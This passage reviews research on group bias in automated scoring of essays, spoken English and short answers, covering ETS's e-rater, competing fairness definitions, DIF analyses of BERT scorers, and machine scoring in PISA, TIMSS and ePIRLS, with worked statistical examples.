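Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012), in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, looked for differences by gender, ethnicity and country on both the GRE and the TOEFL. According to the summary in Wendler and Bridgeman, the GRE part used about 3,000 issue essays and 3,000 argument essays. A related study in the same volume drew up to 3,000 essays for each question, so the sample may have been much larger. On the issue task, the correlation between e-rater's scores and a human rater's was at least 0.75 in every gender and ethnic group, and it was always higher than the correlation between two human raters' scores.

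The average scores from e-rater and human raters were also nearly the same for most groups. But e-rater gave issue essays from mainland China an average of 3.74, while human raters gave them 3.29. The gap for mainland China was smaller on the argument task. On that task, e-rater scored African American test takers lower than human raters did, with an average of about 3.1 compared with 3.3.

Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, set out to explain these gaps. An earlier version of the study, which they wrote with Weng, used essays from July 2009 to February 2010, with 1,000 answers to each of 101 issue questions and 114 argument questions. The researchers built new e-rater models for these essays and compared the scores with one human rating per essay. Wendler and Bridgeman print the results for the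 issue task, including these groups:

| Test takers | Essays | Human average | E-rater average | SMD (e-rater minus human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4,005 | 2.96 | 3.41 | 0.68 |
| India | 7,887 | 2.99 | 3.06 | 0.09 |
| Korea | 1,008 | 2.81 | 2.84 | 0.02 |
| Taiwan | 672 | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.06 |
| White | 56,058 | 4.00 | 3.97 | −0.04 |
| African American | 6,263 | 3.53 | 3.46 | −0.09 |
| Asian | 8,746 | 3.50 | 3.59 | 0.09 |

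The gap for test takers from China was again 0.45 points, in different essays written several years later. Test takers from China made up about 4 per cent of the sample, so the gap moved the overall average by less than 0.02 points, a real case of the masking described earlier. On the argument task, gaps also exceeded the limit for test takers from China, test takers from Taiwan and African American test takers. E-rater scored the last two groups lower than human raters did.

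There is less evidence from the TOEFL. A 1999 study of a much older version of e-rater found that it scored Chinese speakers higher than human raters did, and Arabic and Spanish speakers lower. In the 2012 study, according to The Hechinger Report, e-rater gave higher TOEFL scores than human raters did to test takers from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong.

### Memorised text and feature weights

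Bridgeman and colleagues suspected that schools in mainland China were coaching students to memorise large chunks of correct, general-purpose English. Researchers at ETS call such material shell text, meaning sentences that frame an argument but contain nothing specific to the topic, such as "The reasoning above rests on several assumptions that deserve closer examination." Human raters learn to mark down off-topic text, but e-rater had no comparable ability.

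Two findings on the GRE support this. Although Taiwan shares a language with mainland China, its test takers did not show the gap, which points to schooling rather than grammar. The gap was also smaller on the task that asks for a critique of a particular argument, where memorised text is harder to use. Neither finding is conclusive. The TOEFL pattern did include Taiwan, as well as Korea, and e-rater's argument model may have been harder to mislead, since the version ETS recommended for that task, unlike the one for issue essays, counted topic vocabulary.

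In *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013) tried out a program for detecting shell text on more than 200,000 GRE essays, then used it to select essays for rescoring. They found no sign that shell text had affected the original scores. Because the reported GRE scores came from human raters at the time, this result shows that shell text mostly did not mislead those raters, but leaves open whether it misled e-rater.

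Ramineni and Williamson compared how human raters and e-rater weigh the features of an essay. In the 2009–10 data, issue essays from China were longer than average and contained more language errors, but scored higher on organisation and vocabulary. Five expert raters rescored the essays on which e-rater and the original rater differed most: 90 issue essays from China and 313 argument essays from the three affected groups. Their reviews suggested that e-rater penalised language errors too little, gave too much weight to length and occasionally gave too little to content.

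The experts seemed to follow rules with conditions, whereas e-rater adds up weighted features. For example, an invented model might start at 3.5, add 0.4 for each standard deviation of organisation above the average, and subtract 0.3 for each standard deviation of errors above the average. An essay two standard deviations above average in both organisation and errors would get 3.5 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 3.7. A rater who caps essays with that many errors at 3 would give it a 3, however well organised it is. No set of weights can make a weighted sum match that rule for every essay.

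Memorised text and feature weights can both be part of the explanation. Borrowed paragraphs make an essay longer and its vocabulary richer, while the errors remain in the sentences the writer composed. The machine may give African American test takers lower scores because it undervalues content, but this is conjecture. Reviewing only the most extreme disagreements can show what goes wrong, but not how much each fault contributes to a group's average.

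A 2019 article in Vice put the gaps at 1.3 points in favour of test takers from China and 0.81 points against African Americans. These can't be averages for all test takers in the two groups, because the average gap for China was 0.45 points on the issue task, and the gaps for African Americans were about 0.1 points on the issue task and 0.2 on the argument task. The larger figures would make more sense as averages for the same selection of essays, those with extreme disagreements.

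The human raters may also have been wrong in some cases where they disagreed with e-rater. Ramineni and Williamson found that the structure of the scoring scale strongly influenced the raters. Human scores for the essays from China had a standard deviation of only 0.58 points, compared with 0.75 for white test takers, as one would expect if a rule about errors limited many different essays to a score of 3.

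### The machine as a check on a human

ETS responded by keeping e-rater's scores out of the reported result. One person scored each essay. If e-rater's score was within half a point, ETS used the human score. Otherwise a second person scored the essay and ETS averaged the two human scores, with a further reading if they were more than a point apart. Since human raters gave whole points, the half-point rule in effect required e-rater's rounded score to match the human one. ETS expected 41 per cent of issue essays and 47 per cent of argument essays to need more than one human reading. In its simulation of this check-score design, no group showed a difference of concern.

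A comparison of accuracy alone would have favoured a different design. ETS took 5,950 people who had sat the test twice and used each scoring method on one sitting to predict the writing score from the other, which rested on at least four human ratings. The share of predictions within half a point was:

| Scoring method for each essay | Within half a point |
|---|---|
| One human | 72.9% |
| One human, checked by e-rater | 75.5% |
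| Two humans | 76.6% |
| One human averaged with e-rater | 77.7% |

Averaging e-rater's score with a human rater's was the most accurate method, ahead even of using two human raters. It would also have included half of e-rater's difference from human scores in test takers' results, or about 0.22 points on an issue essay from China. ETS accepted slightly lower accuracy to avoid this.

The design holds up well when the machine is biased. In *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014) deliberately introduced a bias, as if ETS had trained e-rater on a less able group. The number of essays needing another reading rose by 5 to 8 per cent, and the final writing scores agreed more closely with all-human scoring than they had without the bias. A worse machine triggers more human readings, so the fault raises ETS's costs rather than harming test takers.

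Some of e-rater's bias can still affect reported scores, because its scores determine which human errors get a second reading. In a hypothetical group, raters score 20 per cent of essays a point too high and another 20 per cent a point too low, while e-rater's scores are 0.45 points too high on average, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5. Then 44 per cent of the generous ratings stand without a second reading, but only 3 per cent of the harsh ones. The group's average ends up about 0.04 points too high, even though every reported score comes from people. If e-rater scored a group too low, more of the harsh ratings would stand instead. The effect is small, but a programme will not detect it by counting only how often e-rater sends essays to a second reader.

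A bigger problem is that the design misses errors the human rater and e-rater share. If an essay deserves a 3 and both give it a 4, no one reviews the score. Shared errors are plausible because e-rater is trained on the same kind of human ratings it checks. When Bejar and colleagues had GRE essays rescored, the new scores were lower, so the original raters had been lenient. A machine trained on lenient ratings would be lenient too and would not flag them. ETS judged the design mainly by how well it reproduced all-human scores, which would have been just as lenient.

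### How ETS scores the two tests today

In *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, ETS researchers Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) used six samples of essays to argue for combining human and machine scores, instead of using the machine score only to check the human one. ETS's *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores* now says that essays also receive an e-rater score, but doesn't explain how it counts. According to Inspira Advantage (2026), an admissions consultancy, ETS averages the human and e-rater scores if they closely agree, and otherwise averages two human scores.

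The size of the error also depends on how close two scores must be to be averaged. With the same invented error rates as above, averaging only scores within half a point of each other would leave the group's scores about 0.05 points too high, hardly more than under the check-score design. A limit of one full point would leave them about 0.13 points too high. The shorter GRE, in use since September 2023, has only the issue essay, the task with the larger gap for China, so there is no second essay to dilute an error. ETS puts the standard error of the writing score at 0.40 points, so no single applicant could detect a shift of 0.13, but it would apply to the whole group. The measured gap comes from versions of e-rater more than fifteen years old, and the current version may have a smaller gap or none.

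In 2013, Zhang noted that e-rater's scores counted toward TOEFL essay scores alongside human ratings, while on the GRE they were only used to confirm the human ratings. ETS changed the TOEFL in January 2026. The writing section now has ten short sentence-building items, an email and a contribution to a class discussion, according to Magoosh's *How to Improve Your TOEFL Writing Score (2026 Format)*. ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* states that the company's AI scoring engine scores the writing and speaking responses, and that ETS uses human ratings to train and oversee the engine.

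It is less clear how many responses people still read. TOEFL Resources, a blog about the test, quotes an ETS document in which "AI manages most of the scoring" and people review a sample, but calls the wording vague. If that describes the TOEFL, people now check the machine's scores, the reverse of the GRE's earlier check-score method, and most test takers' responses are never read by a person who could overrule the machine. Reviewing a sample can still uncover scoring errors that affect a particular group, if the sample includes enough people from each group. The 2012 findings concern long essays and an older program, so they do not show how the new engine scores a seven-minute email from a test taker in Beijing or Cairo. In the technical manual for the new test, Gu promises updates as evidence on reliability, validity and fairness develops.

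## Spoken English tests: three definitions of fairness on the same data

In its e-rater studies, ETS mostly compared each group's average machine score with its average human score. Other reasonable ways to check whether a machine treats groups fairly can give the opposite answer, as *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications* (Loukina, Madnani and Zechner, 2019) found on a test of spoken English.

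Machines that score speech, like those that score essays, typically use either hand-made features or fine-tuned neural networks, according to *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (Gao, Gales and Knill, 2026). For speech, the features include speaking rate and pronunciation. Some of the networks use the audio, and others, such as Google's language model BERT, use a transcript. A transcript does not record a speaker's accent, although an accent can cause errors in it.

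### The three definitions

All three definitions use the machine's error, S − H, where S is its score for a response and H is the human score. For each definition, Loukina and colleagues fit a regression and calculate R², the share of variation that the speaker's first language accounts for. An R² of zero means first language does not help predict the machine's errors.

Overall score accuracy requires the errors to be equally large in every group. Its measure is the R² of this regression, where b_g is a constant for language group g:

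(S − H)² = a + b_g + residual

Squaring removes the sign, so a machine can meet this definition while being too generous to one group and equally harsh to another.

Overall score difference keeps the sign. It requires the machine to be above or below the human raters by the same average amount in every group:

S − H = a + b_g + residual

Conditional score difference compares only speakers who received the same human score, by adding that score to the regression:

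S − H = a + cH + b_g + residual

Its measure is the R² of this regression minus the R² of the same regression without b_g.

The data came from a large speaking test. Each person answered six questions, with 45 seconds or a minute for each, and trained raters scored the answers from 1 to 4. The researchers selected equal numbers of Arabic, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and Spanish speakers, 4,452 people in total, and set aside a quarter of the 26,710 responses for testing. Average human scores ranged from 2.29 for Japanese speakers to 3.35 for German speakers. The researchers treated the human scores as correct, although two raters' scores correlated at only 0.66.

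### Four artificial scorers

Loukina and colleagues first tried the definitions on four artificial scorers whose workings they knew. One gave random scores. Two added random noise to the human score, without any information about the speaker's language. The fourth predicted the score only from the speaker's native country and the country where they took the test. The table shows the R² for each definition, with "none" where language had no statistically significant effect.

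| Scorer | Correlation with human scores | Overall accuracy | Overall difference | Conditional difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.00 | 0.020 | 0.189 | none |
| Human score, little noise | 0.97 | none | 0.012 | none |
| Human score, more noise | 0.83 | 0.003 | 0.058 | none |
| Country only | 0.44 | 0.011 | 0.002 | 0.207 |

The country-only scorer is the fairest of the four by overall score difference. It gives people roughly the average score of their language group, so its group averages are close to the human raters' averages. But if a German speaker and a Japanese speaker both received a 3 from the human rater, this scorer would give them about 3.35 and 2.29. Only the conditional definition clearly shows this disparity.

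The noisier of the two scorers based on human scores has the reverse problem. It uses no information about speakers' native language, yet it fails on overall score difference because uncertain predictions are pulled towards the average. With a correlation of 0.83, the machine scores keep on average only 0.83², or 69 per cent, of each person's distance from the overall average of about 2.76. The German speakers' average falls from 3.35 to 3.16, and the Japanese speakers' average rises from 2.29 to about 2.43. People with the same human score still get the same machine score on average, whatever their native language. Loukina and colleagues point out that developers would waste their time looking for something unusual in German speech, and would do better to make the scorer more accurate at the ends of the scale.

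A test can meet the conditional definition without measuring anything. The random scorer also meets it, because people with the same human score have the same chance of a good result whatever group they belong to.

The researchers repeated the analysis on 2,700 responses chosen so that every language group had the same distribution of human scores. In this sample, every scorer except the country-only one met all three definitions. The definitions conflict when the groups differ in proficiency and the machine is imperfect, as is usual in an international test.

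### Repairing a real scorer

Next, Loukina and colleagues examined an actual scoring engine, which used speech recognition and 77 features of delivery, grammar and vocabulary, but none of content. They compared it with two other versions. One had a separate model for each first language. The other kept only 34 features, after they removed those that differed most between test takers who had the same human score but different first languages.

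| Version | Correlation with human scores | Overall accuracy | Overall difference | Conditional difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 features | 0.71 | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.062 |
| One model per language | 0.72 | 0.003 | none | 0.135 |
| 34 features | 0.67 | 0.004 | 0.045 | 0.030 |

Each repair improved fairness by one definition and worsened it by another. The separate models centre their predictions on each group's own average, which removed the overall difference but more than doubled the conditional difference. Dropping features halved the conditional difference but made the predictions less accurate. This strengthened the pull towards the average and more than doubled the overall difference. A programme that chose by correlation alone would pick the separate models, in which predicted scores differ most by language among people with the same human score.

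For German speakers, even the direction of the bias depends on the definition of fairness. Compared with Spanish speakers, the 77-feature version scored them 0.11 points too low overall, but 0.16 points too high among people with the same human score. The figures differ because, within a language group, the machine's score rises by only about 0.4 points for each extra point from the human rater. German speakers' human scores average 0.43 points higher than Spanish speakers', so this flattening lowers their relative machine scores by about 0.27 points, and the 0.16-point advantage offsets only part of that. For Japanese speakers, the two effects roughly cancel. Their overall difference from Spanish speakers was not significant, yet at the same human score they received 0.33 points less.

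The SMD did flag the Japanese speakers, at −0.26, because Loukina and colleagues standardised the human and machine scores separately before subtracting. This unusual method stretches the machine's narrow range of scores and largely undoes the flattening. With this method, German speakers' machine scores were slightly above their human scores, but the difference in points put them below.

Loukina and colleagues don't consider any of the definitions more important than the others in principle. Equal accuracy might matter most if each country used the test separately and nobody compared scores across borders. But they would not accept a high-stakes international test that failed the conditional definition.

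Researchers have since applied the same three measures to written tests, for example in *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* (2024). *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), a study of a French certificate, found no bias by gender, task or language of use in its main data. But among essays on which the human raters agreed only weakly, language of use accounted for up to 20 per cent of the variation in one model's squared errors. The researchers call this bias small, but the share is larger than any in the table for the real speech scorers.

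### Errors in the score used for matching

The conditional definition depends on the human score being a good measure of proficiency. Johnson and McCaffrey's work on true scores showed that random errors in that score can create the appearance of bias. The speaking data show how large this effect can be.

With a correlation of 0.66 between raters, about a third of the variation in human scores is error. Because German speakers do better on average than Spanish speakers, a German speaker's expected true score is about 0.18 points higher than that of a Spanish speaker with the same human score. If a machine's scores followed true scores in the same way for every group, and were as flattened as those of the 77-feature version, the machine would still appear to favour German speakers over Spanish speakers by about 0.12 points and to penalise Japanese speakers by about 0.18. If the raters' errors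 are random, this accounts for most of the reported German advantage of 0.16 and about half of the Japanese penalty of 0.33. The remaining 0.15 points or so of the Japanese penalty would need another explanation, such as a feature that works badly for Japanese speakers.

### Matching people on the rest of the test

Testing specialists have long compared equally able people from different groups to find faulty questions. If such people have different expected scores on a question, it shows differential item functioning, or DIF:

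E(X | θ, group A) ≠ E(X | θ, group B)

X is the score on the question, θ is the ability used for matching, and E is the expected value. X can come from a person or a machine, so researchers can run the analysis on both sets of scores and see whether automation changes the result.

Kwako, Wan and colleagues (2022), in *Using Item Response Theory to Measure Gender and Racial Bias*, looked for differential item functioning (DIF) in one short speaking question from ELPA21, a test that several American states give to pupils learning English. They fine-tuned BERT on transcripts from 9,505 pupils in grades 2 and 3. Neither the human nor the machine scores showed significant DIF by gender or home language. This is weak evidence of fairness, because the question was easy. Answers typically lasted under five seconds, and 77 per cent earned the top score. The difference in difficulty for Vietnamese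 speakers also came close to significance, with a p-value of 0.0025 against a threshold of 0.0018, corrected for multiple comparisons. Kwako and colleagues warned that longer questions or older pupils might show more bias.

*Does BERT Exacerbate Gender or L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment?* (Kwako, Wan and colleagues, 2023), a larger study, found that they were right. It covered 15,000 pupils in grades 2–3 and 9–12, with a short, a medium and a long question at each level. Spanish speakers, about half the sample, were the reference group for nine other language groups. The researchers matched pupils on their listening, reading and writing results, but not on speaking scores, because any bias in those would have distorted the matching.

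They then sorted the pupils into ten ability bands and compared average speaking scores within each band:

z = Σⱼ (n_Fj / n_F) × (mean_Fj − mean_Rj) / SD

F is the group under study, R the reference group, and j the band. The weight n_Fj / n_F is the share of group F in band j. In an example with two bands, 60 per cent of a group are in the lower band and score 0.3 points below matched Spanish speakers, while the other 40 per cent score 0.1 points below. The weighted difference is −0.22 points. If the standard deviation is 1.1, z is −0.20. By the usual convention, DIF is weak when the absolute value of z is below 0.17, moderate from 0.17 up to 0.25, and strong at 0.25 or above.

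In grades 9–12, BERT mostly reproduced the group differences in the human scores and slightly enlarged those by first language. The human scores showed moderate DIF by first language, with an average absolute z of 0.196 over the nine groups, and BERT raised this average by 0.025. Gender differences were weak, and BERT did not change them significantly. Small values mean little, because an average of absolute values is above zero even when the differences are due to chance.

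In grades 2–3, speakers of Marshallese and of Mayan languages did worse on the speaking questions than matched Spanish speakers, but in grades 9–12 nearly every group did better. Longer questions generally showed more DIF. In the human scores for the older pupils, average DIF by language was 0.184 higher on the long question than on the short one.

Agreement was also most misleading on the long question. *Mitigating Gender and L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment* (Kwako, 2023) reports that the older pupils' long question was the only single question on which BERT significantly increased DIF by language, by 0.032. Yet BERT's scores on that question correlated with a human rater's at 0.885, compared with 0.841 for a second human, which by the usual argument made BERT ready to replace the second rater.

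The cause is unclear, but one possibility was the transcription software. Kwako transcribed answers from 1,000 pupils by hand and counted the words that the software had inserted, left out or replaced. Among older pupils, these errors amounted to 16.5 per cent of the words on average, but 26.3 per cent for Vietnamese speakers and 9.1 per cent for Arabic speakers. However, BERT did not score Vietnamese speakers significantly lower than human raters did, perhaps because it had been trained on equally faulty transcripts. Accents could not have affected BERT directly, since it received only text. But the human raters heard the recordings, and accents may have influenced the scores used to train BERT.

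### Removing DIF without measuring speaking

Kwako tried two ways of removing the DIF. The first was to train BERT to score answers while unlearning anything that would reveal a pupil's gender or first language, but this made no significant difference. There may have been little to unlearn, because BERT was poor at identifying these attributes and predicted "Spanish" as the first language of nearly every pupil.

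The second method mixed BERT's score with the score one would expect from the pupil's listening, reading and writing:

new score = (1 − w) × BERT score + w × expected score

As w increased, DIF fell for every group, and at w = 1 it disappeared. But at w = 1 the speaking score does not depend on what the pupil said, so, like the random scorer, it passes the fairness check without measuring the construct.

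The experiment also shows a weakness in matching test takers on other skills. A group that has learned English mainly from books may speak less well than its reading scores suggest. Fair raters would give it low speaking scores, and the analysis would show DIF against it. Kwako and colleagues list differences in school curricula and in opportunities for conversation among the possible causes of such gaps. DIF is therefore a reason to look for a cause, but it does not by itself prove that the scoring is unfair.

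A biased matching score can also hide real bias in the speaking scores. Suppose the reading and listening questions underestimate a group's ability, and the speaking raters are equally harsh to it. Matching then pairs the group's members with less able people from other groups. The two get similar speaking scores, so the analysis shows little or no DIF. Matching on the total score, a common method for other tests, carries the same risk if many of the questions share a bias.

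Researchers therefore must choose between imperfect matches. A human rating of the same answer measures the right skill but includes any prejudice the rater has, while results from other parts of the test avoid the speaking raters' prejudice but measure different skills. A programme could run both analyses and investigate any differences in the results. It could also have specially trained raters score a sample of answers from both transcripts and recordings to see whether hearing the speaker changes the score.

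The result can also depend on whether people are matched on one answer or on overall ability. Johnson and McCaffrey describe a machine that captures only part of what human raters judge, for instance fluency but not content. Its scores may differ between groups when people are matched on the score their answer to one question deserves, but the difference may disappear when they are matched on overall ability, and the test as a whole can still be fair. Failing the stricter check on a single answer is therefore not always a reason to reject the machine.

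The conditional definition comes closest of the three to score fairness, provided that the matching score is sound and fair and the test measures speaking. It requires that people who speak English equally well get equal scores, and it allows groups to have different averages. The other two definitions can favor a machine that scores people by their group, as the country-only scorer does. Even a perfect result on the conditional definition would not show whether the same machine score indicates the same proficiency in every group. Loukina and colleagues left this question, known as sufficiency, for later work.

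### Newer speech scorers

Newer neural networks can take in audio as well as words, so they have more information about a speaker's background. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (Labroo, Qian and Knill, 2026) tested whether such a network uses that information. It compared a BERT scorer that received only transcripts with a scorer, based on the speech recognition model Whisper, that received both transcripts and audio. The speakers had taken BULATS, a test of business English.

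For each attribute, such as having Dutch as a first language, the researchers looked for the direction in the network's internal values that best separates speakers who have the attribute from those who do not. They then measured whether moving in that direction would change the predicted score. On their index, 1 means no effect, values below 1 mean a higher score, and values above 1 mean a lower one.

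The Whisper scorer's internal values predicted a speaker's gender with 85 per cent accuracy at the most informative layer, compared with at most 57 per cent for BERT and 50 per cent for guessing. But gender and first language hardly affected Whisper's scores, so a network can contain information about a speaker's background without using it in the score. Although BERT encoded less about the speakers, the index close to its output was 0.52 for Dutch, a strong push towards higher scores, and 1.10 for Gujarati, a slight push towards lower ones.

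The BERT result does not prove bias, because it could also reflect differences in proficiency. Dutch speakers in the data scored 0.82 points higher than everyone else on a six-point scale, and Gujarati speakers scored 0.45 points lower, so the "Dutch" direction may largely be a direction for good English. Labroo and colleagues acknowledge this when they compare each index with the group's scores. Their method cannot separate bias from proficiency because it does not match speakers on proficiency.

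Sample size limits another recent study more severely. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) compares machine scores with human fluency ratings in groups of 4 to 20 speakers. The correlations range from 0.40 for the Taiwanese group to 0.94 for the Thai group, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the Taiwanese group runs from −0.16 to 0.85. Four of the ten groups had only four speakers each, too few for a stable estimate. The researchers decline to draw any conclusion about fairness between groups.

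## Short answers in PISA and school science tests

PISA is an international survey of what 15-year-olds can do in reading, mathematics and science. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs it and publishes each country's average scores. Some questions ask pupils to write a few words or sentences. Pupils don't receive certificates from PISA, so a scoring error cannot keep anyone out of university. But it can distort comparisons between countries, or between groups of pupils within a country, that governments use to judge their schools.

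Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Automatic Short Answer Scoring*, looked for such distortions within Germany. They tested several combinations of text representation and classification methods on 38,722 answers to reading questions from PISA 2015. The most accurate combination showed no discernible difference between girls and boys, but it did show a small but significant bias by home language. It gave slightly higher scores than human scorers did to pupils who mainly spoke a language other than German at home.

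In a sample of this size, even a tiny bias can be statistically significant. If the machine scores one answer in ten incorrectly, and one answer in seven comes from pupils who speak another language at home, a difference of about 0.9 percentage points between the groups is enough to be significant.

A machine can favour one group in this way without picking up any sign of home language. Let p be the share of a group's answers that are right, m the share of right answers that the machine marks wrong, and w the share of wrong answers that it marks right. Then

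machine's share of right answers = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)w

Suppose the machine marks 3 per cent of right answers as wrong (m) and 10 per cent of wrong answers as right (w), whichever group a pupil belongs to. It then gives a group with 70 per cent right answers a score of 70.9 per cent, and a group with 50 per cent right answers a score of 53.5 per cent. The weaker group gains more because it gives more wrong answers, some of which the machine accepts. The machine treats equally good answers equally, so it meets the conditional definition of fairness from the research on spoken English. Yet the gap between the groups shrinks from 20 percentage points to 17.4, and a ministry that relies on the survey would underestimate how much support the weaker group needs.

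### What an international survey has to keep constant

A survey that switches from human to machine scoring needs score equivalence, meaning that people can read the new scores as the same measurement on the same scale. This requires more than similar averages. Surveys like PISA don't simply count right answers, because different pupils get different questions. They use a statistical model of how each question works, for example

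P(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here P is the probability that a pupil of ability θ answers correctly, and the difficulty b is the ability at which P is one half. The discrimination a is how sharply the question separates weaker from stronger pupils. If automated scoring changes a or b, the same answers produce different estimates of ability.

Even errors that are equally common in every country and go equally often in both directions change these numbers. With the error rates from above, the machine's probability of marking a pupil's answer right is

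P*(θ) = w + (1 − m − w)P(θ)

If m and w are both 5 per cent, the curve is 10 per cent flatter, so the question discriminates less well. The errors also narrow the gaps between countries. A country where 80 per cent of answers are right drops to 77 per cent, and one where 30 per cent are right rises to 32 per cent. A survey can correct for this if it re-estimates the curve from machine scores, but not if it keeps the values from human scoring.

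Scoring errors can distort trends even more easily, because surveys measure change by repeating some questions from earlier rounds. For example, 20 questions might link two rounds, and machine scoring might make four of them look harder in one language by 0.2 standard deviations of ability. If analysts assume that all 20 are as difficult as before, and the questions count about equally, pupils tested in that language will appear to have lost about 0.04 standard deviations, or 4 points on PISA's scale, which originally had a standard deviation of 100. Testing more pupils would not reduce this error, because they would all answer the same four questions.

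For this reason TIMSS, an international survey of mathematics and science, requires that scoring guides for repeated questions, and the way raters apply them, stay the same from one round to the next. *Automated and Human Scoring in TIMSS* (Bookbinder, Tyack and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers trained raters from every country and checked their consistency within countries, between countries and over time. In 2023, computers scored many answers that had simple scoring rules, such as numbers and points on a grid. For written answers, the survey used machine learning only to check the human scores.

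PISA can detect some of the damage by checking for differential item functioning, with countries as the groups. According to OECD's *Are PISA reading scores comparable across countries and languages?*, the survey fits its statistical model to many groups at once and checks whether each question works the same way in every combination of country and language. This would probably identify the four questions in the example if the change was large enough. It is harder to detect a machine that scores every written answer in one language too low by the same amount, because the results look much like lower ability. The multiple-choice questions offer some protection because this error does not affect them. If a country's pupils do worse than expected on nearly all written questions but not on the others, the scoring is one possible reason, although the pupils may also just be worse at writing answers.

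### Copying old scores and predicting new ones

PISA began automated scoring cautiously. *Operational Automatic Scoring of Text Responses in 2016 ePIRLS* (Shin, Andersen and colleagues) explains that since 2018 a computer has compared each new answer with a database of answers that people have already scored. If at least five earlier answers match it character for character and all have the same score, the new answer gets that score. Otherwise a person scores it. In 2018 the computer scored about a quarter of written answers.

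Reusing old scores helps with measuring trends, because a common answer keeps its score from one round to the next, but it also preserves any mistake that raters made consistently in the past. It saves less human scoring in languages where words have many endings, because pupils can write the same thing in more ways and fewer answers match exactly. This difference is harmless unless human raters change. Suppose raters everywhere become stricter and reject 4 per cent of the answers they would once have accepted. If acceptable answers are as likely to match as others, 2.4 per cent of them lose credit in a country where old scores cover 40 per cent of answers, compared with 3.6 per cent in a country where old scores cover 10 per cent. The second country would seem to have declined more.

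Shin and colleagues tried a looser form of matching and a scoring model on ePIRLS, a 2016 test in which fourth-graders read simulated websites. They had answers to 50 questions from 67,070 pupils in 15 countries and regions, in 14 languages. The looser matching ignored capital letters, punctuation, word order and some word endings. It could score an answer from only three matching earlier answers if at least 92 per cent of their scores agreed. This reduced the number of answers people had to score by 26.1 per cent on average.

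The scoring model could score every answer. It used XLM-R, a neural network trained on text in about a hundred languages, to turn each answer into 768 numbers, and a classifier to predict the score from them. Its average kappa with human scores was 0.755, above the 0.70 threshold from the ETS framework, but performance varied widely between questions.

The variety of the answers was one reason the machine did worse on some questions than on others. To measure variety, the researchers drew 100 words at random from all the answers to a question, calculated the share of different words among them, and repeated this 5,000 times. The machine tended to do worse when the wording was more varied. A question about a fact in the text allows few good answers, while a question about the message of a story allows many. Shin and colleagues also found that the variety of the answers and the machine's performance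 were related to pupils' characteristics. A reading test of open questions could therefore produce less accurate scores for some groups than a test of factual questions, even with the same scoring method.

The amount of data also differed greatly between languages. The researchers built a separate classifier for each question in each combination of country and language. Each pupil took two of the five tasks, so a question had about 2,600 answers from Singapore, but only about 330 from pupils in Georgia who took the test in Azerbaijani. A programme that automates scoring this way uses the models with the least training data to score answers from its smallest language groups.

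Separate classifiers cause a more basic problem for comparisons between countries, because each one learns from its own country's raters. If raters in one country are lenient and those in another are strict, two classifiers can agree perfectly with their local raters and still give the same answer different scores. High agreement in every country therefore does not prove that scores are comparable across countries.

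A single model for all languages partly avoids this. Okubo, Houlden and colleagues (2023), in *AI scoring for international large-scale assessments using a deep learning model*, trained one on past answers to reading and science questions that follow the PISA framework. The score distributions they estimated from machine and human scoring were highly consistent. They also checked the statistical properties of individual questions, which is the right test for equivalence. Most questions passed, but a few showed discrepancies.

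Those few questions matter more if they link two rounds of a survey. A new question is easy to drop or rescore, but a linking question is harder to give up. If the discrepancy on a linking question occurs mainly in one country's language, it changes only that country's trend. Similar overall distributions are weaker evidence, because one country's scores can rise while another's fall without changing the overall distribution much.

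Jung (2024), in *Automated Scoring in International Large-Scale Assessments*, took another approach to using a single model, machine-translating every answer into English before scoring it. In a trial with six TIMSS questions, eight countries and six languages, machine scoring gave the questions broadly the same statistical properties as human scoring. In a larger trial with three science questions in 42 languages, the best method, unlike the human raters, scored identical answers consistently both within and across countries.

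This result complicates the use of human scores as the standard for judging machine scores. Jung found that some apparent machine errors were mistakes or inconsistencies by human raters. Shin and colleagues found that human scorers had given at least one point to 2,124 blank answers in the ePIRLS data, an odd mistake but a tiny share of the total. Where machine and raters disagree, a programme would have to check the answers themselves to find out which is right, ideally with experts who read several of the languages. Translation can also introduce errors that differ between languages, for instance by turning a vague answer into a precise one.

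The evidence so far supports using these systems to check human scores or to score the easiest answers. Three or six questions are too few to show that a full switch would leave country means and trends intact. An OECD project aims to make a system for coding open answers part of PISA's normal operations and to test AI on longer answers. *Down the cascades of Omethi* (2025) describes a semi-automatic design in which answers pass through a series of scoring methods.

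### Who wrote the training answers

Most science tests for schools have only one language, but many pupils are still learning it. In the United States, schools call them English language learners. They are a minority in most collections of answers, which could affect a scoring model that learns from those answers. Training usually minimises the average error:

average error = s × error for learners + (1 − s) × error for others

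Suppose a change to the model lowers the error rate for other pupils by 1 percentage point and raises it for learners by 10. If learners wrote 5 per cent of the training answers, the average error rate falls by 0.45 points, so the training procedure favours the change. If they wrote half, the average rises by 4.5 points, and the procedure avoids the change.

*Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners* (2025) tested whether this happens in practice, using middle-school pupils' answers to 21 science questions. The researchers trained BERT, the language model used in several of the speech studies, on four sets of answers for each question. The first set came only from English learners and the second only from other pupils. The third mixed the two groups in their real proportions, and the fourth mixed them equally.

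The researchers compared the resulting models' accuracy and mean score gap, the difference between the two groups' average scores. If the gap is 0.30 points with human scoring and 0.36 with the machine, the machine has widened it by 0.06. Measuring this change is the same as comparing how far the machine's average is from the human average in each group, so it is a form of the overall score difference used for spoken English and has the same weakness. Imprecise scoring alone can narrow the gap and hide a penalty for learners who gave good answers.

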